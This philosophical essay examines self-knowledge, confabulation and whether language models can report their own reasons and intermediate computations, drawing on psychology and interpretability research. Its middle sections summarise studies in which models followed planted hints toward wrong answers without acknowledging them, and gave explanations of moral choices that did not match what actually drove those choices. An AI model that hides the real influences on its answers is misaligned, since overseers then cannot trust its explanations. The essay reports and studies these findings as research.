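The second option is worse for some accounts than for others. Shoemaker can leave out reasons, as he can leave out processes, because his argument covers neither. "Managua is the capital of Nicaragua, but I have no idea why I think so" isn't absurd in the way Moore's paradox is, since people say such things about facts they learned long ago. His functionalist explanation doesn't cover reasons either, because the state that makes Nadia say she believes the shop is shut need not make her say anything true about the lights. She may also respond to the news of the power cut without knowing her reason, if her confidence simply drops when she hears it.

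Moran and Boyle can't leave reasons out so easily. They explain self-knowledge by our ability to settle questions in light of reasons, so it would be strange if we knew through that ability what we had concluded but had to guess why. The following three replies are meant to make confabulation less damaging to a view like theirs.

### An obligation to know one's reasons

Keeling argues that confabulation is a sign of how much we expect of ourselves. She begins with patterns that are hard to explain if we only infer our reasons as an observer would. When people explain an opinion, they tend to give a reason for it rather than a cause. Participants who had unknowingly accepted a reversed version of their own moral opinion said things like "innocents should never be hurt", not that their parents had raised them to believe it. People confabulate even when experimenters have told them nobody will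 read their answers, so they can't just be trying to avoid embarrassment.

They also seem readier to do this for themselves than for others. Pronin, Lin and Ross gave pairs of people a supposed test of social intelligence, then told one person in each pair that their score was above average and the other that it was below. Those told they had done well tended to think better of the test. When the researchers then described this self-protective tendency, participants were more likely to see it in the other person's opinion of the test than in their own.

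Keeling's explanation is that we want to have met a rational obligation to know our motivating reasons. She points out that we criticise people who don't meet it. If you say that Managua is the capital of Nicaragua and I ask why you think so, "no reason" is a poor answer, and so is "a reliable website says so, although that's not my reason". The obligation lapses in some cases, such as when you learned the fact so long ago that you have forgotten the source. Since people in general behave as if they had this obligation, Keeling thinks the simplest and most charitable conclusion is that they do. This would support agentialism, which predicts such an obligation.

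A rival explanation is that people feel obliged only to have good reasons, not to know what they are. Keeling answers that they could then admit ignorance, since "I don't know why I think that" doesn't imply that there was no reason. But to most listeners it would sound as if there wasn't one, so someone who felt only the weaker obligation might still avoid saying it, even to herself. Keeling also acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether people confabulate reasons more readily for themselves than for others.

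Even if Keeling is right, her conclusion doesn't save the extended thesis. People can fail to meet an obligation, as the confabulators do in her account. The constitutive thesis is that a rational thinker has self-knowledge, not that she ought to have it. Keeling accepts that we may know our own reasons no more reliably than other people know them, but thinks our knowledge could still be of a different kind.

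Her argument doesn't carry over to a language model. People who feel obliged to know their reasons often give reasons in what they write, and rarely say they have none. A model that learned from this text would answer "why?" with a reason whether or not it wanted to meet an obligation, so its habit of giving reasons isn't evidence that it feels obliged. If some model is a rational thinker, it may have the same obligation as we do, but we couldn't learn that from its explanations.

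The obligation may help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it carried the 1. One of Keeling's examples of an unacceptable answer is that a perceptual mechanism detected patterns on a computer screen and processed them into a belief. That may be true, but it is the wrong kind of answer in ordinary conversation. A report of features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" would also be the wrong kind of answer, which may be part of why the model's training text contains so few explanations like it.

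### The consideration and what made it persuasive

Sandis thinks psychologists overestimate how much confabulation they have found, because they confuse a person's reason with whatever explains why it persuaded her. His example is Professor Moody, who believes he grades essays purely on merit, although his moods affect what he sees in them. In a bad mood, he marks an essay down for a reference to Julio Iglesias that he finds pedestrian but might have found imaginative in a better mood. Sandis says Moody's reason is the pedestrian reference, and his mood only explains why it struck him that way. Similarly, Frank hires Arno instead of Maureen because he falsely believes Arno types faster. He believes this because of a bias against women that he doesn't know he has, but he is right about which consideration he acted on.

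The same may be true of the shoppers, if the stockings on the right really looked finer to them. Constitutive theorists could then include reasons in their thesis and still exclude the causes that make reasons persuasive.

This depends on whether the stated reason made any difference. For Sandis, a reason is idle if the person would have done the same whatever she took her reason to be, and he accepts that some reasons are idle. Jonathan Haidt asked people about harmless violations of taboos, such as a case of incest, and they gave one reason after another for condemning them. When the interviewer showed that a reason didn't apply, they dropped it and kept their verdict. Sandis concludes that they had no reason for their verdict, only causes. He says much the same of people who act on a hypnotic suggestion, and suspects it is true of those who defend a choice they never made.

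It is less clear that the shoppers pass the test. Sandis says the evidence confirms that packaging and position work by changing what people believe about the product. A marketing study gives him some support. Housewives tried the same detergent in three different boxes for a few weeks and complained that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong. But the shoppers may have seen no difference between the stockings until someone asked them for a reason. Keeling thinks this is more likely, since the stockings were identical. An interviewer could have tested this by telling the shoppers that the weave was the same and seeing whether they still preferred the pair on the right.

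The cases that Sandis concedes also matter more for a constitutive thesis than they do for him. He wants to show that we aren't systematically wrong about our reasons, and a few exceptions don't affect that, but a claim about what must be true of rational thinkers can't have exceptions. Even so, these cases damage only half of the extended thesis. If Haidt's participants had no reason for their verdicts, they refute authority, because they thought they had reasons, but they aren't counterexamples to self-intimation about reasons, because there was no reason that they failed to know about.

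### Hints that models follow without saying so

Sandis's distinction helps interpret a common test of language models, in which researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question and check whether the model mentions the hint when it affects the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young 2026) traces this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that cues such as an expert's suggested answer influenced models that never mentioned them in their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason in writing before they answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

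Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influencing a model only if the model switched from its original answer to the one in the hint. This happened in 10,276 of the cases that Young scored, and the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied with the type of hint. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% for those attributed to a Stanford professor, and 35.5% for those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

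These rates depend heavily on the method. Classifying the same cases differently gave 82.6% overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, far more than the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young thinks the difference is partly because the new hints were more explicit.

A hint can affect a model's answer in two ways. If the model treats the professor's opinion as evidence, the opinion is its reason, and an explanation that leaves it out is wrong about the reason. But the hint might make the arguments for one answer seem more convincing, much as Moody's mood made the reference seem pedestrian. Those arguments would then be the model's reason, and its explanation could be correct about that reason without mentioning the hint.

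In many cases the model seems to have considered the hint but left it out of its final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. This looks like a failure to report a reason the model knew. Similarly, a student who copies an answer from a friend and then writes out a derivation may know where the answer came from. Better evidence of mistaken self-explanation comes from cases where the hint changed the answer and the written reasoning never acknowledged it.

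### Making a reason true afterwards

Strijbos and de Bruin reply differently to the problem of confabulation. We usually judge what people say about themselves by whether it matches the state they were in. But when people attribute attitudes to themselves, they also create expectations about what they will do, which they can then try to meet. Strijbos and de Bruin call this "mindshaping", as opposed to mindreading.

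Strijbos and de Bruin imagine a shopper who chose the stockings on the right because of their position, but said she preferred the knitting pattern. Afterwards she buys only stockings with that pattern and recommends them to friends. She was wrong about what produced her choice. But she has made it true that she prefers the pattern, so Strijbos and de Bruin think she has earned some authority about her preference.

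This is the most promising of the three replies, because a belief can come to rest on something other than what first produced it. The woman who got her idea from the shabby sign can start to rely on the dark window. If she would now change her mind when the lights came on, her statement "I think it's shut because the lights are off" has become true. Coliva holds that taking oneself to have a belief can constitute having it, and this view could be extended to reasons in the same way.

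But people don't always live up to what they say. Strijbos and de Bruin describe a parent who sincerely concludes that time with the children matters more than promotion, but keeps working late. Reaching the same conclusion again won't help, and eventually the parent's spouse stops listening. Strijbos and de Bruin object that Moran relies too much on deliberation, when people often have to manage their habits and surroundings too. *Authoring choices and constructing the self*, a blog post, makes the related argument that confabulated reasons can help people connect an attitude with their other attitudes and later revise it. But it also mentions evidence that people's attitudes may change after they explain them, so giving a reason can also make an attitude less stable.

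If a person's stated reason becomes true only when she lives up to it, she didn't know it when she spoke. Strijbos and de Bruin accept this for the shopper's original choice. Their account explains how people can gain authority about their reasons, which is a weaker claim than that rational thinkers already have it.

Language models do something similar within a single conversation. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) asked a model to choose secretly from ten numbered options. The model had not made any particular choice yet, because every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state. Once it had named an option in the conversation, its later preferences matched that option in about 99% of continuations. Its explanations also supported whichever option it had named. When the researchers supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, the model gave that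 reason.

So a model can stick to what it has said, but it does so because its earlier words are part of its input, and a new conversation normally begins without them. The imaginary shopper, by contrast, still had her new preference when she went home. To find out whether a model lives up to its reasons in this fuller sense, we need to test it without its earlier explanation in the input.

### Whether a model's reasons predict its choices

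Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a slightly different question, for example about a patient of another age. They did this once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. If the explanation correctly describes how the model decides, it should make the predictions better. The score is

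(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if the explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, and the score is 33%.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained some information about how they decide. But 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. Some errors were unavoidable because models don't always answer the same question in the same way, but this wasn't the main problem. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6%, when a perfect predictor would have scored 77.8%.

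The explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, where the average score was 6%. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle applied equally to both versions, but the model followed it only when that meant the men would die. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

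A defender of Sandis's view could say that GPT-5.2 did act on the principle the first time, and that the sex of the pedestrians affected how much the principle seemed to matter. Similarly, Moody might give the same essay two different grades and be right both times about what he had noticed in it. But if we always accept this defence, no change of behaviour could show that a stated reason had no effect. Researchers could apply Sandis's own test by telling the model that swerving is morally no different from going straight on. If it still let the men die in both versions, the principle was not affecting its choice.

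Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the difference is small. For the Claude 4.5 models, the scores were 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with another model's. Most of what the explanations contained was available to an outsider, as was also true when Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations with observers' guesses.

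The reasons in these experiments were often complicated. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used simpler choices, such as one between two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easy they were to keep taking. A model chose one and named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni used the model's earlier choices to estimate how much each attribute affected its decisions. These estimates correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the model named the attribute that was decisive according to the estimates only 61.0% of the time. Models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on the label. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the estimates, but the models seem to have been better at choosing consistently than at saying what decided their choices.

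### Preferences that models learned before they could report them

In these experiments, a model could have got its reasons from common sense, since most people care whether a drug is safe. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this by giving models random preferences. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices made on behalf of 100 characters. In one example, Macbeth was choosing a flat, and the researchers had randomly set how much he cared about each of five attributes, such as ceiling height. He was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training examples showed his choices but not how much he cared about each attribute.

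In new conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models' answers correlated with the weights inferred from their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on examples of correct reports raised them to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters whose weights the models had not practised reporting. The highest correlation found for people is about 0.80. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting, because learning to choose in a certain way might also have taught them to describe themselves in a matching way.

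In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) followed the same kind of training over time in Qwen3-32B. Early on, the model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything. Smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports did not become accurate in the same way.

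Atkinson and colleagues compared 32 pairs of models to find out whether the accurate reports depended on the preferences themselves. Both models in each pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. They estimated which parts of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The average similarity between the two was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, which suggests that accurate reports and choices tend to have a common source. The two groups of models overlapped, however, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's reports are ungrounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", like the imagined model that happened to add in columns but would have said it did even if it hadn't.

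In its early stage, Qwen3-32B reliably chose low ceilings but couldn't say that it preferred them. This seems to conflict with self-intimation, because Shoemaker thinks that rational people can't be self-blind about their desires. But the model was choosing as Macbeth would, so what it had learned may be better described as information about a character than as a preference of its own. Bilgrami could add that a tendency to choose low ceilings is a disposition, not a commitment. A weight is also more specific than a reason. Someone can know that she chose a flat for its ceilings without knowing whether they counted twice as much as the garden.

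### Compared with the misreported sum

Misreported reasons are stronger evidence against Moran's and Boyle's views than misdescribed arithmetic is, because these views are partly about why we believe what we do. Neither philosopher suggested that we know how we retrieve the sum of 6 and 9. Boyle's claim is about someone who reasons from one thing to another, so the most direct challenge to it is a model that writes out its reasoning and reaches an answer, but leaves out the hint that changed the answer. Boyle could reply that the model isn't a rational thinker, or that the hint only made the stated reasons more persuasive. Haidt's participants are a stronger challenge because they kept their verdicts after abandoning their reasons, and nobody doubts that people have beliefs.

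Both kinds of mistake matter very little to Shoemaker's account, and about equally, because his argument gives no more reason to expect us to know what a belief rests on than to know how the brain adds.

Views based on commitment fall in between. "I carried the 1" is false as a description of what the model did, but the carrying method still correctly predicts its answer to 37+58. The principle that GPT-5.2 gave for letting the car go straight on predicted the wrong choice once the men and women changed places. If giving a reason commits a thinker to following it in similar cases, the model broke its commitment. Bilgrami allows that people can break a commitment and still have it, provided they are ready to accept criticism and try to do better. A model can easily produce an apology when someone points out the inconsistency, but whether it has the commitment depends on what it chooses in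 a later conversation where nobody has reminded it.

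## Whether the intermediate steps of a calculation are attitudes

Constitutive theorists can treat "I carried the 1" as a mistake about a process. They will find it harder to treat the start of Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation, "I added the ones (6+9=15)", the same way. A person who said that would normally mean that she had judged that 6 and 9 make 15 while working out the answer, 95. Judgments are attitudes, so a critic can object that the model was describing its attitudes after all, and got them wrong.

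The critic has a point about a schoolchild who adds in columns. When she adds 6 and 9, she thinks that they make 15. She relies on this to write down the 5 and carry the 1, and if her teacher told her that they make 14, she would argue or start again. If the constitutive thesis is true, she knows that she thinks this. Whether the objection works in the model's case depends on whether anything in its forward pass was like the child's thought that 6 and 9 make 15.

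### Knowing a sum and judging it

*The Limits of the Doxastic* (Crane and Farkas 2022) distinguishes two things that the word "belief" covers. A standing belief is a state that lasts while a person is asleep or thinking about something else. An occurrent judgment is an event in which a person consciously accepts that something is true. Most adults have believed since primary school that 2 and 2 make 4, but they rarely make that judgment.

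If the model has beliefs at all, it may well have the standing belief that 6 and 9 make 15. Crane and Farkas suggest that every theory of standing beliefs requires the right dispositions, and the model has some of them, since it wrote "6+9=15" in its explanation and would presumably give the same answer if asked. But the explanation described an event, adding the ones on this occasion. The traced circuit gives no clear evidence that this event occurred, because the lookup feature led to "ends in 5" and not to 15. Similarly, a person who has known for years that 25 times 4 is 100 also knows that 5 times 4 is 20, but she needn't have thought of 20 when she said 100.

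So the model may have been right that 6 and 9 make 15 and that it believed this, but wrong that it had judged it a moment earlier. The attitude restriction as it stands doesn't exclude this mistake about its own mind. But the thesis covers only current attitudes, and this limit has the same support as the restriction to attitudes. It isn't absurd to say "36+59 is 95, but I didn't think of 15 on the way", and knowing what you judged a moment ago takes memory, which can fail even if you are rational.

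### Does inferring need an attitude of its own?

The model also wrote that its steps resulted in 95, as if it had inferred the answer from them. Some philosophers think that every inference involves a further attitude. In 2014, Boghossian proposed that anyone who infers something takes her premises to support her conclusion, and draws the conclusion because of this. Philosophers call this the Taking Condition. Suppose Nadia believes that it rained last night, and that if it rained, the streets are wet. On this view, she hasn't inferred that the streets are wet unless she takes those beliefs to support that conclusion.

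The condition separates inference from mere association. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think of how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second because of its content, but he hasn't inferred anything, since his fun isn't his basis for believing in the suffering.

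Critics reply that the condition demands too much. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, mentions toddlers who hear the front door open and say "Dada!" They seem to have inferred who is there, although they presumably lack the concept of one thing supporting another. The condition also threatens a regress. If Nadia had to infer that her premises support her conclusion, that inference would need a taking of its own, and so on. Boghossian answers that we grasp by intuition, without inference, that some premises support a conclusion. He adds that a general attitude can guide us directly, as when a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to his left does so. Smithies thinks the player also makes an inference, but an unconscious one.

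It sounds odd to say "p, so q, but p doesn't support q", which may seem to favour the condition. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, explain the oddness without it. Someone who drew a conclusion while judging that her premises didn't support it would be irrational, because she would be doing something she herself judged to be a mistake. This is so even if people usually draw conclusions without judging whether their premises support them. Wright (2012) also thinks that philosophers should drop the condition.

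This dispute affects how much a constitutive thesis could cover. If Boghossian is right, a child who infers 95 from her columns takes them to support 95. He regards taking as similar to belief but distinct from it, so a constitutive theorist might extend self-intimation to taking. The child would then know something about her reasons as well as her conclusion, though she could still be wrong that they led her to it. If the critics are right, she may have no attitude about whether the columns support 95, and self-intimation would then give her no knowledge of her reasons.

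Boghossian's condition, that a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion, makes the model's explanation look worse. Nothing in the traced circuit seems to represent "near 92" and "ends in 5" as supporting 95, so by his standard the model didn't infer 95 from them. He excludes machines anyway, because we hold their designers, builders or users responsible for what the machines do. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, set a lower standard. They think the core of inference is a transition between sentence-like representations, guided by rules built into the system, and that this is enough for an implicit kind of taking. A network's connections might supply such rules, but it is far from clear that "near 92" is a sentence-like representation.

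### Stich's two criteria

If the circuit infers 95 from a rough size and a last digit, and only beliefs can take part in inference, then the model believes both premises. Gilbert Harman argued this way about vision. He held that we infer how far away things are from stimulations of the retina, and that these stimulations are therefore beliefs. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, agrees that vision probably involves inference, but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. He uses "subdoxastic" for states that help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves.

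Stich discusses an experiment in which the psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one of them retouched to make her pupils larger. The men found her more attractive in that one but couldn't say why, and most couldn't point to any difference. Something in them must have registered the size of the pupils. Stich thinks we are reluctant to call that state a belief, and he traces our reluctance to two features that beliefs normally have.

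One mark of belief is that it is accessible to consciousness. If a normal adult believes something and has no reason to hide it, she will generally say so when asked, and she can become conscious of the belief by attending to it. Stich allows for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis, which some mechanism keeps out of consciousness, but he is much less willing to accept beliefs that are inaccessible to consciousness by their nature.

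Beliefs can also be used freely in inference. Given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help lead to almost any other. If a linguist believes a certain rule of grammar, and also believes that Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken if the rule holds, she will probably conclude that he is seriously mistaken. Ordinary speakers may have the same rule stored in whatever system lets them understand sentences. But if one of them came to believe that Chomsky is seriously mistaken if the rule holds, the stored rule wouldn't lead her to any conclusion about him.

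The test of access for the state "the sum is near 92" is about the sum, so the state doesn't fail just because the model didn't mention an estimate when someone asked how it got its answer. If someone asked whether 36+59 is near 92, the model would probably say yes. But it could work this out from 95, so its answer needn't express the state that was active on the rough path. Stich makes a similar point about the photographs. If Hess had asked the men to compare the pupils, some might have noticed the difference, but they would have been forming a new belief, not reporting one they already had.

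Qwen2.5-7B learned through training to report alterations to its activations, so a model might also learn to report its rough estimates. One could argue from Stich's exception that these estimates had been beliefs all along, but only if something had actively blocked the model from reporting them before training. The exception doesn't apply if training created the first route from the estimates to the model's words.

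### How widely models use their intermediate results

Experiments give some evidence about the second criterion. The lookup feature for a 6 and a 9 is active in many texts that contain no explicit sum. Anthropic's researchers found it active on a table of astronomical measurements, where one period started at minute 6. Earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so this one was likely to end at minute 45. They also found it active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959+36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two 9s, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

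A similar feature can supply an intermediate result. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes (4+5)*3 with 27. Its features for 4+5 push it towards writing "9". When other features indicate that there is more to calculate, the features for 4+5 also feed a circuit that uses the 9 to reach 27.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found even wider reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month is six months after August, for example, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and might have moved six places round. It adds in the same way for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. At the crucial layer, this addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total there. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%.

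They then copied the part of the model's activity that carries the total from one prompt into another. If the model reaches February by first computing 14, copying from "6+8=" into any question about months should produce "February". This kind of copying produced the predicted month about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. Copying in the other direction, from a question about months into an ordinary sum, never made the model name a month. The model gave the predicted total in more than 60% of these cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14.

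*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* is a plain account of the same research from Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of models. It suggests that reuse is common because a network has a limited number of parameters, so training favours using the same ones for related tasks. Goodfire also calls the evidence incomplete. In another experiment, the researchers changed the total directly to see whether the month would change, and had to make the signal many times stronger than it naturally is.

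These states are less isolated than a stored rule of grammar. The same 14 can lead to "14" or to "February", depending on the question. But this wide use isn't free use, because in all these cases the features only add two numbers, much as a pocket calculator can add prices, minutes or months. The cases differ only in where the numbers come from and what the model does with the total.

A test closer to the Chomsky example would give Claude 3.5 Haiku an arbitrary rule. An experimenter could tell it that parcels go to Leeds if their two numbers add up to between 80 and 100, and otherwise to York, and then ask about a parcel marked 36 and 59. The right answer is Leeds, but the model might get it from the finished total of 95. Tracing the answer could show whether the rough estimate led to it directly. If it did, and if the same happened with other arbitrary rules, the estimate would be working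 much like a belief.

Llama 3.1 8B sometimes fails to use a total that it has. It gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. October is month 10, so the total here is 30. When Feucht and colleagues copied the model's activity from such questions into ordinary sums, the correct total appeared in 63% of cases. A person who had reached 30 might also struggle to convert it to June, but she could at least report that number.

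### Adding correctly and missing a mistake

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found a clearer failure to use a total. They gave four small models short word problems with worked solutions and asked them whether each solution was valid. Some solutions contained the same mistake twice, such as "5+8=16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." All four models always gave the right result when they had to complete the equation themselves, but they had great difficulty detecting the repeated mistake. Qwen-2.5-1.5B correctly judged both the faulty solution and a faultless version of it only 12% of the time. When just one of the two numbers was wrong, it managed this about 60% of the time, and a version specialised in mathematics was almost perfect.

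The models were mostly checking whether the two numbers in the solution matched. Parts of the attention layers in the middle of the network respond when the digits agree, so the models tend to accept 16 followed by 16 even though the correct total is 13. A probe could recover the correct total only from higher layers, after this check. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added activity from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B near the bottom of the network, accuracy on repeated mistakes improved by around 81%.

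Someone who is thinking that 5 and 8 make 13 should object to "5+8=16". These models had a state that carried the 13, but it formed too late to affect the check. Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result that forms in a high layer can't influence lower layers until the model writes it as a token and takes that token as input. Far stronger models now exist and may catch such mistakes easily, but any network built this way has the same constraint, which limits how freely an unwritten result can combine with everything else the model has learned.

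This is evidence about states within a single pass, so we shouldn't conclude that the models lacked the standing belief that 5 and 8 make 13. People also overlook mistakes in sums they could do correctly.

### The charge of circularity

A critic can now present constitutive theorists with a dilemma. If states such as "near 92" are beliefs, the model has beliefs that it can't report, and it looks self-blind about them. If constitutive theorists reply that these states aren't beliefs because the model can't report them, the attitude restriction is circular. Rational thinkers would know all their beliefs only because nothing they were unaware of would count as one.

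The first half is weaker than it looks when applied to the estimate. If "near 92" is a belief, self-intimation implies that a rational model believes it has this belief. It doesn't imply that the model will mention the estimate when asked about its method, or know that the estimate helped produce 95. Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably agree that it believes the sum is near 92, just as it would agree that the sum is less than 200.

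The critic has a harder case in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which accepted "5+8=16" even though it had a state that carried the total 13. If that state was a belief, the model seems to have accepted a solution that contradicted what it believed at the time, without any sign that it detected the conflict. Constitutive theorists would do better to deny that the state was a belief, but they need a reason that doesn't appeal to self-knowledge.

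Stich separates the ability to express a belief from the ability to say that one has it, though the two usually go together in adults. A toddler who believes that there is milk in the cup can tell you that there is milk, but may be unable to answer if you ask whether she believes it. If access means only the first ability, using it to define belief isn't circular, for the same reason that Shoemaker's limit to "available" beliefs needn't be.

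### Criteria that don't mention reports

Another way to avoid the circle is to leave reports out of the definition of an attitude and ask whether the same states still fail to qualify.

One candidate for the mark of an attitude is that it responds to reasons. In a familiar illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal. Measuring them changes your belief about their lengths but not how they look. An experimenter could give Claude 3.5 Haiku 36+59 and then say that the 59 was a misprint for 29. If the estimate on the rough path fell to somewhere in the sixties, it would be responding to the correction. If it stayed near 92 and only the final answer changed, it would be more like the way the lines look. The published traces of the sum don't include a test like this.

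The standard of free use in inference can also be stated without mentioning reports. By this standard, "near 92" is probably not a belief, and Llama's 14 is a borderline case. It is hard to say how freely a state must be usable to count as a belief. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* considers people whose behaviour conflicts with what they say. It argues that neither the states they express in words nor the states that show in their behaviour are perfectly responsive to evidence or perfectly integrated with the rest of their thinking. If both kinds are equally good candidates for belief, as the paper concludes, imperfect integration alone can't rule a state out.

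In his blog post *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, which shares its title with Stich's paper, Smithies argues that integration isn't enough to make a state a belief either. He imagines someone whose stored rule of grammar leads her to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, although she has no inclination to judge that the rule holds. Drawing that conclusion would be irrational, so he thinks she doesn't believe the rule. For Smithies, beliefs are subject to rational norms and subdoxastic states aren't. It is irrational to believe both a claim about grammar and its opposite, but not to believe a claim when your language system represents the opposite.

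Those norms don't mention self-knowledge, so constitutive theorists could use them to pick out beliefs. But Smithies explains the norms by claiming that a belief can justify other beliefs only because it also justifies the thinker in believing that she has it. He argues for this claim separately, but a constitutive theorist who built it into the definition of belief would be assuming much of what the constitutive thesis is supposed to establish.

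Philosophers also distinguish what a person does from what happens in a part of her, such as her visual system. This distinction doesn't help if a state belongs to the person only when she can know about it. Smithies suggests that the state's content must be accessible to consciousness, which is safer, since being conscious of a sum isn't the same as knowing that one believes it. Boghossian relies on responsibility instead. We can criticise Nadia for a hasty conclusion, but not for how her visual system detects edges. We can also criticise a child for thinking that 6 and 9 make 14, but we can hardly criticise an adult for one step in a count so fast that she mistakes the counting for remembering.

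Using responsibility as the criterion also raises problems. Smithies points out that toddlers and dogs seem to believe and do things for reasons, although we don't hold them responsible. The criterion would also make Bilgrami's account circular, because he already makes responsibility depend on self-knowledge.

Free use in inference is the best of these criteria for constitutive theorists, because experimenters can test it without asking the thinker anything about herself. The criterion also leaves their thesis open to refutation. Suppose a later model combined its rough estimate with whatever else it knew, was rational, and had the concept of belief. If it sincerely denied believing that the sum was near 92, self-intimation would be false.

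Stich ends by asking why access and free use go together, and suspects this is no accident. Shoemaker's functionalism offers an explanation. A state that can combine with everything else a rational person understands can combine with her concept of belief, which is enough to make her ready to say "I believe it". A detection theorist can also explain the link, since the mechanism that detects beliefs might just be connected to the system in which they combine.

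### Whether the model has attitudes at all

All of this assumes that the model contains something that self-knowledge could be about. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that language models can't introspect because they lack a lasting subject, and also mentions a more basic doubt about whether their internal states are mental states at all. Shanahan has suggested that a chatbot plays a character, which can have beliefs as a character in a novel can, even if the model has none. Zakharova compares the resulting text to a fictional diary, which can be full of introspection although its supposed writer never existed. "I added the ones" would then be a line in the diary, and looking for the judgment behind it would be pointless.

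Zakharova also cites Jonathan Birch's observation that each step in a conversation with a chatbot is a separate piece of processing, and that different steps may run in different data centres. This is stronger evidence against a subject that introspects over time than against standing beliefs. A model's weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, so whatever disposes it to answer 15 persists too. A small model like Llama 3.1 8B can also run on one computer from start to finish. But a lasting disposition doesn't require a lasting subject, since a printed addition table also gives 15 every time someone consults it.

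If models have no attitudes, the constitutive thesis doesn't apply to them, and the misreported sum is neither a counterexample nor support. The problem of intermediate steps would remain, because people's calculations have them too. Crane and Farkas doubt that our unconscious minds divide neatly into separate beliefs. They think that when we explain someone's behaviour by her beliefs, we use a simplified model of something less definite. If so, there may be no answer to whether an adult who counts very quickly from 4 to 7 believes, for a few hundredths of a second, that she has reached 6. Constitutive theorists can accept that, because their thesis needs clear cases of belief and of processing, but not a sharp line between them.
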